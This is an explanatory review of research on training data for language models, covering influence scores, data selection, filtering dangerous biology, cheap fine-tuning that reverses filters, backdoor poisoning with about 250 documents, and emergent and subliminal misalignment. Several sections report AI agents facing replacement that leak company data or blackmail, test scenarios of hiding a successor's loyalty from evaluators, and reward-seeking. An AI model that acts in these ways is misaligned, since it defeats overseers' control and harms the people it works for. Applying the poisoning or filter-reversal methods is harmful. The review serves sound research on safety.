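MAGIC shows that the basic idea of influence estimation works in deep networks, at least for small removals and when training is smooth enough that small changes in the data have small effects. Critics have long argued that influence estimates are too fragile to trust in these networks, and their criticism still applies to the approximations that are practical for large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

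### What influence scores find in language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply the method to large language models, using EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was sparse, and in larger models the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the query. Scores fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query. For example, a training text containing "Paris is the capital of France" would have little influence on a query that began "The capital of France is". These findings describe the scores, which the researchers could not check by retraining models of that size.

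Sindlinger and colleagues ran a check of this kind on small models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a particular point of grammar or two names linked by a fact. For the queries that only the first model got right, they looked at whether the removed sentences were among the ten with the highest scores. The largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens.

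The success rate depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right construction. For words such as "himself", the success rate was at most 30%, while BM25, a standard search method that matches words, reached 100%. For facts, the success rate was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% named both.

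Some of these apparent misses are reasonable. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself" without containing "himself". The count for facts was also strict because a sentence had to contain both names, although the team had removed some sentences with only one. The scores do find relevant text, but a high score is weak evidence that a sentence states the fact.

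Word matching has an unfair advantage when the relevant text repeats the words of the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reduced this advantage by swapping names in the training texts, for example Google for Microsoft. With a billion-parameter model, the best attribution method then found 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50 results, compared with 31% for BM25, a word-matching method. Broad behaviours of chat models are harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kowal and colleagues in which standard scores picked out examples related to the general content of a query instead of the trait under study.

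### Choosing data by influence

A developer can also use influence to select training data, by scoring every example for its effect on the model's answers to a set of target questions and keeping the highest-scoring ones. The main difficulty is the amount of computation this requires. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much work as training on it once, so scoring a whole pool with the model that the developer wants to train takes about as much computation as training on all of it.

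For *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to measure the trade-off between using compute to select data and using it to train. LESS, a gradient-based method, did best when every method could select the same amount of data and the compute used for selection was not counted. When it was counted, BM25 and a small text-embedding model did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS became worthwhile when a model with 7 billion parameters chose data for one with 70 billion, or when a developer could reuse the gradients for about 10 to 20 tasks.

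Results for pretraining are similar. Jiao and colleagues took copies of a billion-parameter model from two points partway through its training, finished each with a short run on selected web pages, and averaged its scores on seven tests. One of the selection methods, MATES, saves compute by measuring the influence of a sample of documents and training a small language model to predict it for the rest.

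| Selection method | Compute | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1× | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| BM25 | 1× | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.07× | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| MATES | 1.13× | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Gradient similarity | 11× | 47.6 | 50.3 |

The differences between the selection methods are too small to rank them with confidence, but gradient similarity used about ten times as much compute as the classifier without producing better results. In the team's fine-tuning experiments, LESS did no better than random selection on any of three tests. Yin and Rush got better results from LESS with a different pool of instructions.

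Scoring documents one at a time also ignores overlap. Two near copies of an excellent page would both get high scores, although the second adds little. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* that selecting documents by their individual scores diverged from selecting them by their combined effect after only about a hundred documents. Their method, Group-MATES, measures the effect of training on pairs of documents and learns to give a lower score to a document that resembles those already chosen.

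They tested Group-MATES on DCLM's corpus, which classifiers had already filtered. At 412 million parameters, the CORE scores were 21.4 for random selection, 21.8 for the educational classifier, 22.3 for MATES and 23.5 for Group-MATES. At 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were 29.5, 29.3, 30.3 and 30.7. This is the best evidence that selecting data by influence can improve a model even after ordinary filtering, but the advantage over MATES shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4 at the larger size. Selection also added 14% to the compute used in the smaller run and 7% in the larger one, which could have been used to train the random baseline for longer.

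In a study of computer code, Xing and colleagues found that measured influence scores were useful for choosing training data but predicted scores were not. They ranked 20,000 samples by the measured effect of a single training step on each one, and further training on the top half gave better results on most programming tasks than training on the bottom half. Measuring every sample in a large corpus would take too much computation, so they trained a small model to predict the scores, as MATES does. Even when the model had 80,000 examples to learn from, the correlation between its predictions and the measured scores never exceeded about 0.16, and the data it chose were no better than random data.

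The scores also changed during training. Scores from a model that had seen 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with scores from the same model after 100 billion. Between 80 and 100 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.69. A developer therefore has to keep updating the scores, at least early in training. Deng and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their error analysis. In their experiments, choosing data during training by its effect over the next few steps often worked as well as or better than scoring all the data over the whole run.

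Developers may also want to find the few examples that do harm. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, LESS scored 0.70 with a billion-parameter model, and WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful content, scored 0.83. The team then added conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, which developers use to make models safer. LESS's score fell to 0.52 because it often misclassified these refusals as unsafe, while WildGuard scored 0.82.

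## Pretraining data and safety: removing, adding and tampering

A developer can remove a whole subject from the pretraining data instead of scoring every document for the harm it might do. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, such as teaching a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away, often within a few hundred training steps. Teaching the model a subject it never learned should be harder than removing its refusals. Developers can also add documents to influence how a model behaves, and attackers may be able to plant documents too.

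### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They worked with a fairly harmless stand-in, the background knowledge covered by a public test called WMDP-Bio. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms that a language model drew from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms pass without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed in this way.
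2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and rejects those that it scores as too close to the subject.

Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. For the finished models, however, the team used the classifier only on the midtraining data. In pretraining, they discarded every document the keyword search caught, 8.4% of the total. A stricter version did the same in midtraining, without using the classifier.

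Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering. WMDP-Bio scores can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. EleutherAI, one of the laboratories involved, reports in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that scores for general knowledge and common sense barely changed, although the stricter filter slightly lowered MMLU.

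The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. All the models improved on the test, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, failed much sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about the removed biology from the same text.

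Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what it never learned, although its user could run the same search. Circuit breaking helped against supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. If a model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer could take advantage of this limit by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withholding it from everyone else.

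The team also tried adding false biology to the midtraining data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess.

### Filtering single tokens

A page on a harmless subject can contain a few sentences on an unwanted one. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages and found that it had learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose to remove medical knowledge and keep closely related knowledge of biology, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

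A classifier marks the medical tokens. The method then either lets the model read them as context but excludes them from the training loss, or replaces them with a placeholder. Either way, the model can still train on the rest of the page. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged medical prediction as much as document filtering did, but harmed biology prediction less.

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens replaced had a loss on medical text no lower than that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a large difference in compute can correspond to a much smaller difference in loss. If every doubling of compute lowered the loss by 3%, using 1/7,000 of the compute would raise the loss by about 48%,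 and using 1/30 would raise it by about 16%.

Tests of medical knowledge are a more direct measure. Models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline on other subjects. Token-filtered models answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

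### Protein models and the cost of recovery

Filtering looks much less durable in a study of protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. The study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a public collection of proteins, with and without viral proteins. Their strictest filter also excluded close relatives of the viral proteins, removing 4.8% of the collection in total.

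Removing viral proteins from the training data mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. One test measures the rank correlation between a model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Some other families showed almost no loss, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to how well a filter works on a particular family.

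Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which cost less than 80 dollars. By the usual formula, that is under half a per cent of the model's pretraining compute. Larger models needed more compute to recover, which could become a real obstacle at much larger sizes. The researchers trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original models of this type. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped.

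This contrast with Deep Ignorance is smaller than it looks. By the same formula, the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models used about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the 14 to 24 needed to restore the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack costs about 50 dollars and conclude that less than 100 dollars would reverse the text filter. But the filtered language models still scored below the unfiltered one at the end of the attack, so full recovery would cost more than 50 dollars, and neither team measured how much. The text filter seems to have been somewhat harder to reverse, but both studies show that the computing required is a weak barrier to attackers.

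Access to data probably matters more. Most viral protein sequences are already in public databases, labelled by species, so an attacker doesn't have to find and sort them. The papers and test questions behind WMDP cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous text to be even harder to collect. Models may also learn protein sequences faster than biology text. Proteins in one family resemble one another, so a model may learn the pattern of the whole family from a sample, while it has to learn many of the facts in a biology paper separately. This second explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

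Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of leading language models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did filter their data, leaving out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites a study in which fine-tuning partly restored the missing abilities, and concludes that such filters slow misuse but do not block it. Scale AI and several partners found that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or the sensitive data. Their results offer some support for controls on data, since removing one viral family mostly affected predictions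 about that family, and models did not readily compensate by using data on other families.

### Toxic text

Filters work less well against bad conduct, such as insults or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford cite three studies, led by Shayne Longpre, Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li, on removing toxic text from pretraining data. Models trained on the filtered data produced less toxic text but were harder to teach how to respond to toxic requests. O'Brien and colleagues add that in Maini's and Li's studies, filtered models that had gone through safety training were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team ran further attacks on the models from Maini's study and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. A prompt containing a few examples of bad behaviour could also make the filtered models behave badly.

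A likely reason is that a model has to recognise toxic text before later training can teach it to avoid such text. If it has seen almost none, it may have only a vague internal representation of what to suppress. Including some toxic text in pretraining can therefore make the finished model safer, if the developer does the later training. A developer who releases a model straight after pretraining still has good reason to filter out toxic text.

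O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference from biology is how much a model needs to know. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Rudeness and compliance need no precise knowledge, and a user can prompt for them with a few examples. They present this as speculation, but Rathi and Radford's results fit it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so missing medical facts did not hinder teaching good conduct.

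### Stories about AI

Web text also describes how AI systems behave, often badly, from science fiction to research papers on deception. A model that learns to predict this text and is then told that it is an AI assistant might behave as the text leads it to expect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" and ran the first controlled test of it. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's corpus and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data:

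- one on the unfiltered data
- one on data from which keyword lists had removed most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data
- one on the unfiltered data plus model-written documents about AI systems that behave badly, equal to about 1% of the tokens
- one on the unfiltered data plus the same share of documents about AI systems that behave well

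The added documents took the form of news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, stories and film plots. They explained why the AI chose one action and avoided the other.

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation, such as designing the model's own successor, and offers a good and a bad action. Here the bad action is to make the successor loyal to the current model's goals while hiding this from evaluators. The team drew 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources, then generated thousands of training documents about scenarios like the one in each question. They wrote the other 1,503 from textbook material and made no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training:

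| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The added stories of bad conduct did not change scores on the textbook questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that adding such stories makes a model worse. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary web discussion of AI has some effect. The effect of the good stories is too large to dismiss, and it carried over to questions with no matching documents. But a language model wrote all the questions in the same two-choice format, and the model under test may have learned only which kind of answer sounds like the good AI in the stories.

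The team then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million conversations for fine-tuning and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Given a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation) to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the bad action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories. Post-training did not lower the second model's rate further, perhaps because the safety examples used were more about misuse by people than deception or power-seeking by AI.

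The model trained on stories of bad conduct ended up better than the unfiltered one, with or without the system prompt, which counts against the theory. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly, as in the studies of toxic text. The result could also be due to chance, because each model was trained only once. Some models that were given the bad stories only late in training were still worse after post-training.

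Good stories also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them throughout. The late version used about a tenth as much added text and could start from an existing model. The models trained on good stories lost 2 to 4 points on average over seven tests of ability, but the one trained on them throughout fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test.

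Multiple-choice questions show which option a model selects when given a dilemma, but not whether an agent would notice the same dilemma during a long task or what it would do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad stories, then gave all the copies reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

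On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, models trained on good or bad stories mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score. The researchers suggest that reading about AI misconduct makes the subject more prominent to a model, whether the stories end well or badly. This could also explain the awkward result in the original study. Adding good stories clearly changes answers to questions like those in the stories, but the evidence that it changes an agent's conduct is much weaker.

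### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Another approach adds documents about the principles behind a model's intended behaviour. Some developers write these principles in a model spec or constitution, then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. Because these conversations alone can leave the reasons for the behaviour unclear, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before fine-tuning that trains the model on many model-written documents discussing the spec.

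In their simplest demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the preferences from the same conversations. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Because the fine-tuning data were identical, the earlier documents must have determined how each copy generalised from them.

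Li and colleagues then tested agents that work with a company's email and discover that the company may replace them. An agent can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Fine-tuning used only short conversations, with no tools and no such discovery. The table shows how often two models took harmful actions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
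| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. This is stronger evidence than answers to multiple-choice questions, because the agents had to find the dilemma themselves. But the spec included specific guidance on self-preservation, the motive under test, so the result does not show that a general statement of good values would work as well. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost the same low rate without the documents. At that point the test was too easy to show whether the documents still made a difference.

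Models also behaved better when the spec explained the values behind its rules, or added more detailed rules, than when it gave the rules alone. Explanations did more than extra rules to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

Anthropic uses related documents in training its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's study found no lasting benefit, but it used only stories and left out safety training, so the two results do not directly conflict.

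### When later training disagrees

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later data can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. Midtraining documents taught the charter. In the fine-tuning examples, the charter and the lowest price always led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which one to follow. When the two later led to different choices, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time.

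The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which price took priority. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised the large model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing an AI following them.

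Other experiments also found that the effects could fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that the advantage of their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied reinforcement learning on harmless prompts to the cheese models. Their cheese preferences remained at 90% or higher, but their pro-American preference ended between 19% and 89%. The fine-tuning examples had shown the cheese preferences directly, while the models had to infer the wider pro-American preference.

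Together, these studies suggest that such documents can determine what a model infers when its fine-tuning examples allow more than one explanation, but do not reliably protect against later examples that contradict them. The invented trading world is much simpler than a company's real training, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones tested.

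### Poisoned documents

Attackers can exploit the same openness to new text through data poisoning, which means planting documents in a training set to change the resulting model. They often aim to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its prompt. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make the attack harder as models grew, since larger models train on more text.

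In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They varied the number of poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. One possible reason the number needed doesn't grow with model size is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

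In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when researchers tested a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through training. The pretraining experiments involved simple, conspicuous effects and models far smaller than the largest in use, so they do not establish that 250 documents could implant something subtler in a leading model. The figure counts only documents that the model trained on, and ordinary quality filters would remove some poisoned documents before training.

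Even so, the result means that developers cannot rely on random sampling to find so few poisoned documents in their sources. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set contained about 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Ordinary tests of the finished model are also likely to miss a backdoor, because they don't include the trigger.

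Developers therefore need to know where each source came from, when they copied it and who could have changed it. A source's size is a poor guide to how much checking it needs, since one small website can hold 250 documents. The public summaries of training data that the European Union requires are too general to help with this.

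## Fine-tuning data: capabilities and unintended traits

Fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora, but they largely determine how a chat model answers. Their size lets researchers rebuild them many times, changing one choice at a time. These experiments show which examples improve a skill, and that a model can pick up unintended traits from examples that look fine to a reader.

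### How many examples a skill needs

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, and used no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums and a how-to site, and the team wrote 200 itself. People judged the answers of the fine-tuned model, LIMA, to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. In tests with a smaller model, filtering the forum training data for quality raised the average rating of the model's answers from 3.33 to 3.83 on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source brought no gain. The team concluded that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

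In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) tried a similarly small set on harder problems. They chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and added worked reasoning from a Gemini model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this set solved 50% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Training on a random 1,000 questions gave 36.7%, and training on the whole pool gave 53.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so those scores are 15, 11 and 16 correct answers. The selected set needed much less training than the whole pool, but it beat the random set by only four problems, which is weak evidence that the selection method helped.

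The most systematic study is *OpenThoughts* (2025), by Etash Guha and colleagues, who ran more than 1,000 experiments on questions with worked reasoning in mathematics, code and science. They went through the choices one by one:

- Questions from the one or two best sources worked better than a mixture of many sources.
- Keeping the questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, worked better than the kinds of classifier that developers use on web text.
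- Collecting 16 different answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the set.
- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, by two to three points, although R1 did better on some of the tests itself.
- Discarding answers that failed various checks brought no significant gain.

The final set has 1.2 million examples, made up of about 75,000 questions with 16 answers each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 15 to 21 points higher on three hard tests than a model of similar size that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

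The last finding on the list is the most surprising, but it resembles Niklaus and colleagues' finding that incomplete word-problem solutions trained better models than complete ones. Long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many useful steps. Other work also suggests that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better model. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a model trained on its own answers to financial questions scored the same as one trained on the answers of a more advanced Chinese model. All three work for CTGT, a company that offers such models to businesses.

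LIMA and OpenThoughts seem to reach different conclusions about how much fine-tuning data a model needs, probably because they train different skills. A model can learn the style of a helpful reply from a few hundred examples, but its ability to reason at length keeps improving with more examples.

### Tasks and graders as data

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so the data consist of the tasks, the software environments where the model works on them and the graders that score the results. *ScienceIDE* (2026), for example, turns scientific programs into repair tasks. The instructions give the file, the line and the type of fault, and the agent has to work out what the code should compute. The grader compiles the repaired program and runs the simulation. Such training can involve more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, according to Reflection AI's *Beam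 Model Technical Report* (2026).

The difficulty of the tasks matters as much as their subject. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the task teaches nothing. With a pass-or-fail grader, a success rate of p and eight independent attempts, the chance of this is

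p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At a success rate of 1%, 92% of the groups are wasted, compared with 43% at a success rate of 10% and under 1% at 50%. A good set of tasks for one model may therefore be useless for a weaker or stronger one.

Models also learn from whatever the grader checks. In the short training runs that *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined, scores on mathematics problems rose strongly under a strict grader, which accepted answers only in the required format, but changed only modestly under a lenient one. Most of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in the required format.

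*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) changed only the grader between training set-ups. One grader gave credit for an exact match with the reference answer, another for partial word overlap, and a third for overlap plus the right format. Agents trained with each grader soon beat the untrained model, which gave an exact match 9.2% of the time. Agents trained with the two overlap graders came to search less and write less, while those trained on exact matches kept searching. The most accurate grader varied with the random seed, so the study is better evidence of how graders affect agents' behaviour than of which grader produces the best scores.

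A grader can also mislabel attempts, as a human annotator can. In ScienceIDE, an agent that runs out of budget partway through a repair scores zero, the same as an agent whose repair is wrong.

### Varied tasks and reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the grader never checks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits in an evolving population. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks, a simple form is

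change in rate ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of attempts with the trait, and η measures how strongly one training step favours high-scoring attempts. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at coding tasks mention the tests, and these attempts pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50% of the time. With η at 0.5, one step raises the share that mention the tests by 0.8 points. If the gap in pass rates stayed the same, that share would exceed 95% within a hundred steps. Mentioning the tests need not cause the better results, since it may only be more common in careful attempts. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the traits they measured in language models trained with GRPO.

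Safety researchers worry about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A model that considers faking a test result, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking, and it behaves well only as long as it expects cheating to be caught.

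Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. For example, if a developer spreads 10,000 training updates evenly over ten environments, a skill that is useful in only one of them gets about 1,000 updates, compared with about ten if there are 1,000 environments. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in every environment, so it can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

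An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Enough task variety could make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it was very rare at the start, and the variety needed grew as a power of its initial rarity. But the argument applies to every general strategy, including reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. More varied tasks should therefore strengthen good habits too, and which strategy dominates depends on how common each is at first and how well it scores.

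The experimental evidence is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test in which they taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, because the two models were trained differently. Neither experiment tested the prediction directly, because neither varied the number of environments while holding compute fixed.

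### Emergent misalignment

Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far beyond what its examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. Nothing in the set concerned ethics or AI. The team then asked the model general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set, the rate was about 6%.

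In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. Models trained on this data did not become misaligned, so the code alone was not the cause. It mattered that the assistant in the original data gave insecure code to users who had not asked for it, which suggests that the model learned something about what sort of assistant it was. In another version, the assistant gave insecure answers only after a trigger phrase. This created a backdoor, and the model behaved badly only when a prompt contained the phrase.

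Even on the chosen questions, most answers were normal, and an open model with 32 billion parameters gave abnormal answers only about 5% of the time. Later work at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the effect. But other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, also cause it, so it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to code.

Side effects of this kind are hard to predict, though people can anticipate some of them. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist and others, 2026) describes a contest in which entrants predicted how fine-tuning models towards or away from each of 24 traits would change all 24. The winning entry's predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the measured results, or 0.28 if its blank cells count as predictions of no change. Guessing would get about 0, and the organisers put the highest possible score at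 0.85.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training examples that show no sign of it, whereas a reader could find the bad code in the emergent misalignment examples. Anthropic published the main study, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, in 2025. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

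Worse traits can pass in the same way. When the teacher model had emergent misalignment, the student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of general questions, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

The effect depended on teacher and student having the same starting point. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why. Its answer to a number question is a + b, its preference for owls is b, and both parameters start at 0 in teacher and student. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student trains only on that number answer. Each step raises a and b equally until they add up to 1, so b ends at 0.5 and the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's number answer were a − b instead, the same training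 would end with b at −0.5.

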